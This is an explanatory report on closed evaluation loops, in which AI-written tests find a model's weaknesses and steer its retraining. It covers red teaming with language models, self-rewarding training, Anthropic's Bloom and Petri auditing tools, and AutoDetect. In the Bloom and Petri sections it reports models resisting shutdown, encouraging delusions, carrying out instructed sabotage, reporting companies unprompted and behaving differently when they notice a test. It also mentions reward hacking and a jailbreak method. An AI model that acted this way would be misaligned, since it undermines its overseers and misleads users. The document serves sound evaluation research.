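# AI-written tests that find a model's weaknesses and steer its training

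## What is a closed evaluation loop?

A closed evaluation loop is a way of improving an AI language model by using its test results to determine what it learns next. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Developers then train them further to follow instructions, solve problems and decline harmful requests. To check that training, developers have mostly relied on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and answers that people wrote in advance. In a closed loop, a language model can write the questions, and the tested model's mistakes determine the next batch of training data. The retrained model then takes a new test, and the cycle repeats.

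*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), gives two reasons for the interest in such systems. Expert-written training data is expensive and hard to produce in quantity, and human feedback may stop being informative once a model matches its supervisors in some domain.

### Steps and roles

Each round of the loop has five steps:

1. A model writes a set of test cases.
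2. The model under test answers them.
3. A grader marks the answers.
4. A person or a program examines the failures and works out what they have in common.
5. The developer trains the model on new data aimed at that weakness, then tests it again on new cases.

Papers use different names for the participants, so this report uses the following terms. The *examiner* is the model that writes the test cases, or *items*. The *student* is the model that takes the test and later receives the training. The *judge* is the model that grades the student's answers. The *answer key* is whatever counts as the right answer: a reference solution, the output of a program, a source document, a rubric, or sometimes just the answer that most of the student's own attempts agree on. One model can fill several roles. It can write an item, answer it and grade the answer in three separate calls, each with a different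 prompt but the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

Diagnosis should be a separate step because a failed test does not always call for more data. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) reports a case from the Chinese company Baidu. After a further round of training, a model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by almost 47% in relative terms. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, because the training code had ignored the marker that ends a text. When the model was trained on the same data with that marker included, its score rose from 25.14 to 66.44, higher than before the further round of training. This case used existing benchmarks rather than tests written by an examiner model, but an automatic loop that responded to the low score by adding reasoning data would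 have treated the wrong fault.

### How a loop differs from a generated benchmark

If a language model writes a benchmark once and the developer only publishes the scores, the process ends after the first three steps. A benchmark that renews itself need not form a loop either. LiveBench, one of the examples in the survey by Yang and colleagues, keeps adding questions drawn from news and scientific papers, but only so that the measurement stays current.

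Yang and colleagues describe self-improvement as a four-stage lifecycle in which the model collects or generates data, selects what is useful, updates its weights, and refines its answers when it is used. A fifth component, evaluation, runs alongside all four and becomes "the trigger of the next iteration rather than a terminal report." Any gap it exposes suggests what to do next, such as gathering new sources if the model's knowledge is out of date or writing exercises for a skill that lags.

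The survey also sets two conditions for self-improvement, continuity and autonomy. Continuity means that each round builds on the results of earlier rounds. Autonomy means that the process runs without ongoing human annotation or correction, although outside programs and teacher models may take part. A loop can be closed without being autonomous. If an engineer reads the failures every week and approves the new training data, the loop is still closed because test results determine what the student learns.

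Some uses of the term are looser. *TRACE Bench* (2026), a test of role-playing AI agents, has a feature called "Closed-Loop Benchmark Evolution", which turns lines of questioning that exposed a failure into reusable scripts for the simulated user in later runs. This feedback makes the test better at finding weaknesses, but it isn't used to train the model being tested.

### A worked example

Suppose an examiner writes 100 office arithmetic questions and the student gets 30 wrong. Of those 30 failures, 18 involve counting the days between two dates. Whether that is a weakness depends on how many date questions the test contained. If there were 60, the student failed 30% of them, the same rate as on the other questions, so the test gives no evidence that dates are a particular weakness. If there were 25, it failed 72% of them but only 16% of the rest, so the developer has found a weakness.

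Suppose the first test had 100 questions, and the student missed 18 of the 25 about dates and 12 of the other 75. The examiner writes several hundred new date problems with worked solutions, the developer trains the student on them, and the student takes a second test with the same mix of questions. The questions themselves are new, since repeating the old ones would partly measure memory. The student now misses 8 of the 25 date questions and again 12 of the other 75. Its overall failure rate has dropped from 30% to 20%, but two tests of this size could differ by that much by chance (a 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points). The failure rate on date questions alone has dropped from 72% to 32%, which is much less likely to be chance. Some of that drop may still be luck, because the developer chose this skill for its bad score, and a score chosen that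 way may have been worse than the student's true ability.

Now suppose that one model writes the questions, the key and the grades, and is also the student. Suppose it has learned that every fourth year is a leap year, which is slightly wrong because 2100 will not be one. It writes a question about how many days separate 27 February and 2 March 2100. The right answer is three, but its key gives four. As the student it answers four, and as the judge it marks that answer correct, so the error never appears among the 30 failures. If the student happens to answer three on some attempt, the judge records a failure, and the next round of training data reinforces the wrong rule. The retest uses a key with the same fault, so the score goes up.

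In that arrangement, the failure rate measures how often the model disagrees with itself. This is still useful, because a model that usually handles dates correctly can use its better answers to train away its occasional mistakes. But it cannot discover an error it makes consistently without an outside check. For dates, a ten-line calendar program would be enough. Tying test items or grades to such a check is called *grounding*.

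### Training methods

Developers can turn failures into changed behaviour in several ways, and each asks something different of the judge and the answer key.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student on prompts paired with good answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. The worked date solutions above would serve as the answers, but they would need to be correct.

Preference optimization needs only pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. It trains the model by shifting probability from the worse answer towards the better one. A common version is direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the pairs without first training a separate model to score answers.

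In reinforcement learning, the student produces its own answers, a judge or a program gives each one a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The student can learn to give any answer that scores well, including one that exploits a flaw in the scoring.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Alpaca, a chatbot from Stanford University, is an early example. Its training answers came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, according to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023).

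Low-rank adapters let a developer carry out any of these methods with fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction. For a weight matrix *W* of size *d* × *k*, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* has size *d* × *r*, *A* has size *r* × *k*, and *r* is small. If *d* and *k* are 4,096 and *r* is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which makes it practical to retrain after every test.

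### Early history

Researchers developed the parts of the loop over about two years. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, combined the first four steps. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before users do. The student was a chatbot that ran on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the individual weights). The examiner, also Gopher, wrote half a million questions from a prompt that began a list of questions to ask someone. The judge, a 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher trained to recognise offensive language, flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as failures. By comparison, the team's reference dataset of attacks by paid human adversaries had 2,598 opening questions, and Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 attacks.

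Perez and colleagues then sorted the failures into 100 clusters by similarity of wording. The questions in one cluster asked what the chatbot would do without rules or consequences, or if it were invisible, and the chatbot tended to play along. From this they inferred that its prompt or training data needed more examples of a speaker rejecting a premise. They also traced an offensive joke to the training corpus, where it occurred 546 times. When they trained the examiner by reinforcement learning to provoke offensive replies, its success rate rose above 40%, but its questions became repetitive, with 78% containing the word "invisible". They proposed the fifth step, either retraining the student on its failures or training examiner and student jointly, but did not carry it out.

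Later in 2022, Perez and another group of co-authors published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which used language models to write whole evaluation datasets rather than provocative questions. Human raters checked the items.

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used a model to write training data. The researchers started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, then had GPT-3 produce more, showing it eight tasks at a time and discarding new ones that overlapped too much with old ones. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. In a sample of 200, one of the researchers judged 92% of the instructions valid but only 58% of the outputs correct. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this material still raised its score on 119 unseen tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. An OpenAI model trained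 on human-written data scored 40.8. Much of the gain probably came from learning the format, since the original GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and fail to stop at the right point. The method did not test GPT-3 for weaknesses to decide which tasks to generate.

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added a selection step. The model wrote instructions to fit existing web documents, picked the best of the resulting examples and trained on them, over two rounds.

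In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model they were training grade its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each from 0 to 5, averaging three gradings. The best and worst answers formed a pair for DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as graded by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 15.38% and then 20.44%. In the conference version, they ran one more round and reached 22.97%, half the previous gain. They expected the improvement to level off.

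Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little or not at all, which led the team to conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. That reading fits the leap-year example. It also fits the stripped-down version of self-rewarding in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper where the reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* in round *t* is

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x),$$

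the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to that answer. Training on this reward strengthens answers that the model already favours, whether or not they are true.

Later work tried to improve the judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses the weakness in mathematics by having the model grade individual reasoning steps. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving can also lead to reward hacking, in which the student raises its score without giving better answers. A follow-up method, Meta-Rewarding, therefore has the model grade its own judgments and uses the results to train the judge.

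Self-rewarding training still lacked the diagnosis step of the five-step definition. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote the prompts and did not base them on the student's failures.

### Degrees of shared origin

In nearly all these experiments, the model that wrote the test and the model that took it were related. The general term for this is *shared origin*, and it varies in degree.

The examiner or judge is most closely related to the student when both have the same weights, as when Gopher wrote test questions for Gopher, or when Yuan and colleagues' model graded its own answers. Models of the same family are slightly less closely related. One developer builds them with similar methods and largely similar data, but they differ in size or later training. The small Gopher judge and the large Gopher chatbot were related in this way, as were Llama 2-Chat and the Llama 2 student.

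A model can be distilled from another company's model. Alpaca started from Meta's weights and was trained on answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. If text-davinci-003 had also graded Alpaca, it would have been scoring imitations of its own answers.

Models from unrelated developers are the most distant from each other, but they are seldom fully independent. Their developers use the same web crawls, Wikipedia and public code. One model's judgements may also influence which documents another is trained on. Yang and colleagues describe how FineWeb-Edu, a public training corpus, selects its documents with a filter trained on ratings from Meta's Llama 3. A developer with no tie to Meta who trains on that corpus is therefore using documents that a Meta model helped to select.

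Perez and colleagues saw an advantage for internal testers in using an examiner closely related to the student, because they expected a large overlap between the problems a model has and the problems it can find. In one exchange, the examiner asked about an organisation whose email address the student had memorised, which an unrelated examiner might never have asked about. They also recognised that biases from the training data limit both the examiner and the judge. To compensate, they generated hundreds of thousands of questions so that topics the examiner seldom raised would still come up. More questions would not fix the leap-year case, where the examiner does ask the question but the answer key is wrong.

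## How does a model write test questions, and who decides the right answers?

Each test item needs a question and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Either can be flawed even if the other is sound. The answer key may be wrong, or the question may test something other than what the developer intended.

### Writing items with Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of the same name for testing how models behave, which Anthropic released in December 2025. A researcher first writes a seed, a configuration file that describes one behaviour, names the models to use and may include example conversations. The behaviour might be delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. Bloom then turns the seed into a test in four stages, each carried out by a language model.

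In the first stage, understanding, a model reads the description and the examples, then writes a fuller account of how the behaviour might come about and why it matters. Later stages receive this account, which keeps them on topic and makes their models less likely to refuse to write unpleasant material.

In the next stage, ideation, a model proposes scenarios. Each scenario sets out the situation, the person the student will talk to, any tools the student can use, and the student's system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot). One might involve a user who believes they communicate telepathically with their pet. The researcher can set how varied the scenarios are. At a diversity setting of 0.2, a test of 50 items has ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each.

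In the rollout stage, the examiner acts out each scenario with the student by playing the user and inventing the results of any tool the student calls. It adapts to the student's replies until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length. The student never moves a real file or contacts a real person, so Bloom can't capture behaviour that depends on actual consequences.

In the last stage, judgment, a judge reads each transcript and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. It can also score other qualities, such as how realistic the conversation was. The main result is a failure rate called the elicitation rate, which is the share of conversations that score 7 or more for the behaviour.

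### How far to trust the scores

Nobody knows the true rate of delusional sycophancy in a given model, so Gupta and colleagues could not check Bloom's rates directly. They first tested the judge by scoring 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and having 11 models score the same transcripts. The table gives the Spearman correlations that Anthropic reports for six of those models. A value of 1 means the judge and the researchers ranked the transcripts in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated. The other five models fell between the highest and lowest values in the table.

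| Judge | Correlation with hand-assigned scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 |

The Claude models probably did best partly because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by looking at where those models went wrong. The sample is also small, at 40 transcripts, so a 95% confidence interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.92. But Opus 4.1 and the researchers agreed best about the lowest and highest scores, which matter most when a cut-off decides what counts as a failure.

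The second check used ten "model organisms", versions of Claude whose system prompts each told them to show a particular quirk. Bloom held 50 conversations with each and 50 with ordinary Claude, and neither the examiner nor the judge saw the system prompt. The scores distinguished the prompted version from ordinary Claude for nine of the ten quirks. For example, the prompted version defended the dignity of inanimate objects in about 70% of conversations, while ordinary Claude almost never did. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read those transcripts and found that ordinary Claude promoted itself about as often as the prompted version.

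This was a fairly easy test for Bloom, because the description used to instruct each model organism was also Bloom's guide to what to look for. A developer running a closed loop would also want to find flaws that nobody has described yet, and the experiment gives little evidence about whether Bloom can find them.

Gupta and colleagues then ran Bloom on 16 leading models of the time, with three tests of 100 conversations for each of four behaviours. Opus 4.1 was both examiner and judge. Besides delusional sycophancy, they tested for self-preservation (resisting shutdown or replacement), self-preferential bias (favouring itself when it should judge neutrally) and instructed long-horizon sabotage, where the system prompt tells the student to pursue a hidden harmful goal during a long, ordinary task.

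The rates ranged from 0 to about 90%. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on sycophancy and sabotage, 10% on self-preservation and 43% on self-preferential bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88% on sycophancy and 87% on self-preservation. Models from the same developer could differ greatly. On self-preservation, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 7%, while the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 85%. The Claude models had the lowest scores overall, but a Claude model wrote and graded the tests. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 were the only models that repeatedly remarked on being tested, so their rates may understate how often they would show these behaviors in ordinary use.

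The questions also depend on which model writes them. When Gupta and colleagues asked four models to write 100 questions each to test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the others, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Two developers using different models to write the questions could therefore test the same model for the same bias and find different weaknesses to train on.

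Examiners also differ in how well they draw out a behaviour. In one comparison, several examiners ran the same scenarios on a Claude model prompted to become more and more peppy. With GPT-5 as examiner, that model scored about one point higher than ordinary Claude, but with the other examiners it scored about six points higher. A low failure rate can therefore mean either that the student is sound or that the examiner was bad at provoking failures.

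### Exploring with Petri

Bloom needs someone to name the behaviour first. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool for the earlier stage, when a developer doesn't yet know which behaviour to worry about. A person writes seed instructions, each describing a scenario and how to act it out. In one, a hospital administrator asks an AI system to review a patient's case, and the files show that the hospital will shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. The examiner, which Petri calls the auditor, acts out the scenario with the student. Unlike the original version of Bloom, Petri lets the examiner rewind the conversation and try another approach, or write the opening of the student's reply and let the student continue. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, including deceiving the user and self-preservation.

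Petri's first release had 111 seed instructions, which Anthropic used on 14 models. Many scenarios are unrelated to any given dimension, so a model's average score is a poor measure of how common a behaviour is. The scores are useful for comparing models and for finding transcripts that a person should read. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is.

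Petri also depended on people for scenario ideas. In Anthropic's experience, the models of late 2025 were good at varying a scenario but poor at inventing realistic ones from scratch. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and recommends that people writing more start by brainstorming broadly, drawing on real incidents and conversations with colleagues.

Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* announced that the third version of Petri incorporates Bloom and that Meridian Labs, a non-profit, has taken over its development. In the combined tool, documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the developer chooses one model to write the scenarios, another to act them out and a third to judge. These models can come from different companies. Each scenario can have variations, such as a different user name or a more desperate tone. If a student fails one version and passes when only the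 name has changed, the failure may have little to do with the behaviour under test.

### When items test the wrong thing

An item is valid if failing it shows that the student has the weakness the item is meant to test. Petri's developers ran into several threats to validity when they tested whether a student that found evidence of wrongdoing at a company would report it to outsiders on its own initiative. The examiner sometimes asked leading questions, such as whether any authorities should know, so the student only had to follow the suggestion. Some models also tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents described this as safe. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models were partly playing along with a story. Training such a student to be more discreet about real wrongdoing would address the wrong problem.

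Unrealistic items are a related problem, because a student that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic found that Petri's examiner, when playing a user, wrote the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in real chats. For Petri's second version, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a classifier that made the examiner redo implausible messages. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. But they also made the temptations in the scenarios less obvious, so some students missed them and passed without having to resist them.

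The most closely examined model-written questions come from an older paper, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Perez and his co-authors generated multiple-choice questions in bulk and then filtered them. A model wrote each question from a description of the behaviour and a few examples, and a second call to a model labelled which choice counted as showing the behaviour. Crowd workers checked samples and, according to the paper's abstract, agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

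Two years later, *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* (Dev and Hobbhahn, 2024) examined the collection's 24,500 questions about risks from advanced AI. Humans wrote roughly a third of them. Some of the model-written questions had hints in the answers, such as "PICK THIS". Other records had answer choices but no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. In two categories, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the whole answer key was inverted.

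Dev and Hobbhahn also compared models' answers to human-written and model-written questions. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. Dev and Hobbhahn took this as a sign that the two sets measure different things. The inverted key may explain the gap in this category more simply. If it was still in place when Haiku took the test, a true rate of 12% would have been recorded as 88%. But it can't explain the whole pattern, since most of the 16 categories showed a significant gap. When Dev and Hobbhahn generated new questions with a better model and steered it towards the topics that people had chosen, the average gap shrank to two or three percentage points.

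They also asked GPT-4o-mini to grade the questions. It gave the model-written ones an average of 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2, although it was told to give 3 to any question with the wrong label. A high grade from a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. Human raters have sometimes preferred model-written questions too. In *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024), they gave GPT-4's questions the top mark in 84 of 180 ratings, considerably more often than they gave it to human-written ones.

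Automatic checks look more reliable than they are when most questions are sound. If 50 out of 1,000 questions are flawed, a checker that approves everything is right 95% of the time. Moore and Diana (2026) reviewed 14 research reports in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* and found that high overall accuracy often went with poor detection of flawed questions. In *Small, Private Language Models as Teammates for Educational Assessment Design* (2026), some model evaluators accepted too many questions and others too few, and the results depended on which model had written the questions.

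Asking a model to revise its questions does not always improve them either. In *Towards High-Quality Model-Written Evaluations*, Elstner and Raldua Veuthey (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 25 questions over four rounds, and GPT-4's ratings of the questions fell. The project lasted one day and omitted the usual step of discarding failed rewrites, so it is weak evidence against revision in general.

Dev and Hobbhahn proposed a more direct check they call limit testing. They tell a model to answer first in the most power-seeking way it can and then in the least. If its answer to a question doesn't change, the question can't distinguish a power-seeking model from a harmless one, and they discard or rewrite it. The check works for tendencies but not for skills, because telling a model to be as good as possible at algebra doesn't give it the ability to do algebra.

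### Where the answer key comes from

Bloom's judge can assess whether a reply is sycophantic. Gupta and colleagues advise against relying on it to decide whether a complex mathematical solution is right or a program works, because it may not be capable enough to tell. Such questions need a separate answer key, and the main kinds of key fail in different ways.

| Source of the key | What counts as right | Error it lets in |
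|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | The answer that model gives | Its own mistakes |
| Majority vote | The answer most attempts agree on | Mistakes the voters usually make |
| Code execution | A program's output, or passing a set of tests | A program that solves a different problem, or poor tests |
| Hidden document | What the document states | Outdated or false documents, and questions that make no sense without them |
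| Rubric | A judge's reading of written criteria | Missing or badly drawn criteria, and uneven grading |

A stronger model is the most convenient source of right answers, since it can write a key for almost any question. But when the stronger model is wrong and the student is right, the student loses the mark. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write the answers in *AUTODETECT*, a system for finding weaknesses, and had three annotators check 150 items. The annotators judged 87.3% of the reference answers correct, though they agreed with one another only moderately. With a sample of that size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 93%.

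Choosing the right answer by majority vote doesn't require a stronger model, but it amplifies any existing tendency toward right or wrong answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model answers it nine times. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time. If that chance is 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time, so the answer key is less reliable than a single attempt would be.

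Running code avoids this, since the result doesn't depend on any model's own answer. The remaining risk is that the code doesn't match the question. If a question asks for the number of working days between two dates and the examiner's program counts every day, the program will run without errors and produce a wrong answer key. In programming tasks, there is also a risk that tests check too little and let faulty solutions pass, or are so specific that they reject correct solutions their writer didn't anticipate.

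In the hidden-document method, the examiner writes a question about a source that the student can't see. The examiner doesn't need to know more than the student, only to read the source accurately. But if the facts have changed since the source was written, a student that gives the current answer will be marked wrong. A question can also be unclear without its source. For example, a student can't answer "By how much did revenue rise?" without knowing which company and year the question refers to.

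Rubrics suit behaviour and open-ended writing, where no single answer is right, but the criteria themselves often introduce errors. When Gupta and colleagues measured self-preferential bias, they counted every choice of the student's own entry as a failure, whatever reason the student gave. A student that picked at random among three equally good entries would therefore fail a third of the time. This error matters more when deciding whether a particular student needs further training than when comparing students on the same items.

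### How wrong keys fill the failure pile

Errors in the answer key shift an ordinary benchmark's score by a few points. They do more damage in a closed loop, because the loop selects items on which the student and the key disagree, and errors in the key produce disagreements.

Let *a* be the share of items that the student truly answers correctly and *e* the share of items with a wrong key. Suppose that key errors fall independently of the student's errors, and that a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong key. The student then appears to fail in two cases. Either its answer is wrong, which happens on a share 1 − *a* of the items, or its answer is right and the key is wrong, which happens on a share *ae*. The apparent failure rate is

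$$F = (1 - a) + ae,$$

and the share of failures that are really faults of the key is *ae*/*F*. The next table works this out for a test of 1,000 items, using the 12.7% from Cheng and colleagues' check for *e*.

| Student's true accuracy | Wrong answers | Right answers marked wrong | Apparent failure rate | Failures that are faults of the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 64 | 56% | 11% |
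| 80% | 200 | 102 | 30% | 34% |
| 95% | 50 | 121 | 17% | 71% |
| 99% | 10 | 126 | 14% | 93% |

When a student model is right half the time, most of its apparent failures are real mistakes. At 80% accuracy, a third of them are errors in the answer key, and above about 89%, most of them are. A loop that trains on failures therefore trains more on the examiner's mistakes as the student improves. Even a perfect student would appear to fail 12.7% of the items, so a loop that runs until there are no failures would never stop.

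The training data is worse than the last column suggests, because under these assumptions every item with a wrong key ends up among the failures, including those the student also got wrong. If the developer fine-tunes the student on the reference answers to its failed items, the share of wrong answers in the training data is *e*/*F*. This is 42% for the student at 80% accuracy and 74% for the one at 95%, though only 12.7% of the original keys were wrong. Scattered errors mostly add noise, but if the examiner always gets leap years wrong in the same way, the student can learn the wrong rule.

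Independence is a strong assumption, because examiners and students probably both make more mistakes on hard questions. If all the wrong keys fell on items that the 80% student also got wrong, none of its failures would be due to the key alone. The result would change much less for the 95% student, which gets only 5% of the items wrong. Even with the greatest possible overlap, wrong keys on another 7.7% of the items would turn right answers into failures, and these would make up 61% of its failures.

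The other assumption, that wrong answers never match wrong keys, is least safe when examiner and student are related, as in the leap-year example.

A developer can reduce the problem by checking the keys of failed items before training on them. For the 95% student, that means checking 171 items out of 1,000. The developer can also get a second key from an independent source and keep only the items where the two keys agree. If each source is wrong 12.7% of the time and they never make the same mistake, this removes every wrong key but discards about 24% of the items. The discarded items are likely to include many of the hardest, which may be the most useful for training a strong student.

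## How do found failures become a diagnosis and then training data?

A developer cannot tell what to train a model on from a list of failed items, even after the items with wrong answer keys are removed. Two models can each fail 30% of a mathematics test but need different exercises, because one makes mistakes in long calculations and the other misreads geometry problems.

Loops are simplest to run when the examiner is a separate, stronger model, because it can write good answers as well as questions. The results are harder to interpret, though, because a student trained on a stronger model's answers tends to improve whether or not anyone diagnosed its weaknesses first.

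### How AutoDetect searches for weaknesses

AutoDetect, the 2024 system from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, was an early version of the whole process. Cheng and colleagues applied it to instruction following, high-school mathematics and Python programming. They split the examiner's work into three roles, called the Examiner, the Questioner and the Assessor. GPT-4 plays all three, writes the answer key and grades the student.

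1. The Examiner divides the task into categories and gives each category up to six "knowledge points".
2. The Questioner writes five seed questions for a knowledge point. The student answers them, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 10 against its own reference answer. A score of 3 or less counts as a failure.
3. The Questioner looks at earlier questions and their scores, with the student's worst results ranked first, and writes a new question meant to score lower still. The student answers, GPT-4 grades, and the result joins the history. This step runs ten times.
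4. The Assessor reads the low-scoring cases and either proposes a new weak point or declares the list complete. The Examiner accepts a proposal if it covers an important part of the task and differs enough from the existing points. An accepted point goes back to step 2.

The fourth step adapts the categories to the student. Among role-playing tasks, for example, the Assessor added business and financial scenarios for Llama-2-7B-Chat but historical, poetic and satirical ones for GPT-3.5. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the method finds weaknesses specific to each model. They also found that repeated runs on the same model revealed different problems, so some of these differences may be due to variation between runs.

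A benchmark average would have hidden some of the failures. Models that scored above 90% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, often got simple geometry wrong. When asked for the largest angle of a triangle with sides 7, 24 and 25, Mistral Large answered 82.82 degrees instead of 90.

The table gives the failure rates for four of the ten models that Cheng and colleagues tested.

| Student | Instructions | Mathematics | Programming | Average |
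|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 43.3% | 88.8% | 74.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.2% | 43.8% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10.2% | 38.7% | 15.7% | 21.5% |

These figures are useful for comparing models, since the ranking they produce has a correlation of 0.95 with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. But they overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the Questioner searches for failures. On instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed 56.8% of the questions from the search stage alone. Each knowledge point contributes five seed questions and ten from the search, so the model must have failed only about 16% of the seed questions.

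The annotators judged 98.0% of GPT-4's questions reasonable and 87.3% of its reference answers correct, and they agreed with 88.7% of its pass-or-fail grades. Their instructions allowed them to consult GPT-4's analysis of each answer, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

### Targeting or distillation?

Cheng and colleagues next fine-tuned the students on about 1,000 of the questions, paired with GPT-4's reference answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check, rose from 32.3 to 42.5. Llama-2-70B-Chat went from 51.9 to 65.0 on GSM8K. Stronger students gained less. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had little room to improve on GSM8K, where it went from 92.2 to 92.4, but it also rose only from 42.3 to 46.9 on MATH, a harder benchmark.

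GPT-4 wrote all the answers, so this is distillation, and a weak student model would probably learn something from 1,000 GPT-4 answers to any sensible questions. Two comparisons in the paper help show how much the targeting added.

In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the questions that AutoDetect had produced when testing GPT-3.5. The model improved less than it did with questions aimed at its own failures. GPT-4 wrote the answers in both cases, so only the target of the search changed. This is good evidence that the choice of questions matters, but it doesn't show why. Questions that GPT-3.5 fails are harder on average, and a much weaker model may learn less from them. The advantage of targeting the model's own failures could come from setting the right level of difficulty rather than from finding particular gaps.

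The other comparison used three ways of producing questions for the same student. Self-Instruct generates varied tasks without using the student's failures. OPRO is a search method that gives a language model its previous attempts and their scores, then prompts it for a better one. Cheng and colleagues adapted PAIR, a method for bypassing a model's safety training, to ordinary tasks. The failure rates in the table are for instruction-following questions.

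| Training data | Failure rate of the questions | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 32.3 | 18.9 | 13.4 |
| Self-Instruct | 20.4% | 35.7 | 21.5 | 14.6 |
| OPRO | 72.9% | 34.8 | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| PAIR | 62.3% | 37.2 | 24.6 | 15.2 |
| AutoDetect | 56.8% | 42.5 | 25.9 | 18.7 |

Training on the untargeted Self-Instruct data produced about a third of AutoDetect's gain on IFEval, slightly more than a third on GSM8K and less than a quarter on HumanEval. If the answers in the two datasets were equally good, these fractions are a rough estimate of how much of the gain distillation achieves without a diagnosis. The HumanEval comparison is the weakest because the benchmark has only 164 problems and the two methods differ by about seven.

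OPRO's results suggest that failure rate is a poor guide for choosing training data. The student failed OPRO's questions most often and learned least from them on two of the three benchmarks, IFEval and HumanEval, and no more than from Self-Instruct's on the third. Cheng and colleagues found that AutoDetect's categories forced it to cover the whole task, while OPRO and PAIR kept exploiting the same few weaknesses, so the student mostly learned the same few lessons from their questions.

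They also ran the loop for three rounds on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and its IFEval score rose from 34.3 to 43.3, 45.4 and finally 47.1. The first round brought 9.0 of the 12.8 points gained. The later gains correspond to about eleven and nine prompts, and either could be due to chance. Progress may have slowed because the loop repaired the largest weaknesses first, or because the student quickly picked up GPT-4's way of handling instructions and then had less to copy. Three rounds of untargeted data would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the untargeted comparison covered only one round.

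AutoDetect also depends on GPT-4 being better than the student. Cheng and colleagues expect weaknesses to become much harder to find once the student matches the model that tests it.

### Breaking a score into slices

AutoDetect starts with categories and writes questions to fill them. Li and colleagues, the Baidu team that traced a fall in reasoning scores to a missing end-of-text marker, instead sort existing benchmark questions by what they require. They diagnose weaknesses by "capability slice", a group of questions that share four conditions: the information the student has to work from, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it, and the required form of the answer. One slice might contain questions that require combining evidence from a whole passage and giving a short, exact answer. A slice is narrower than a benchmark, which mixes many skills, and more reliable than a single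 question, which a student can fail by accident.

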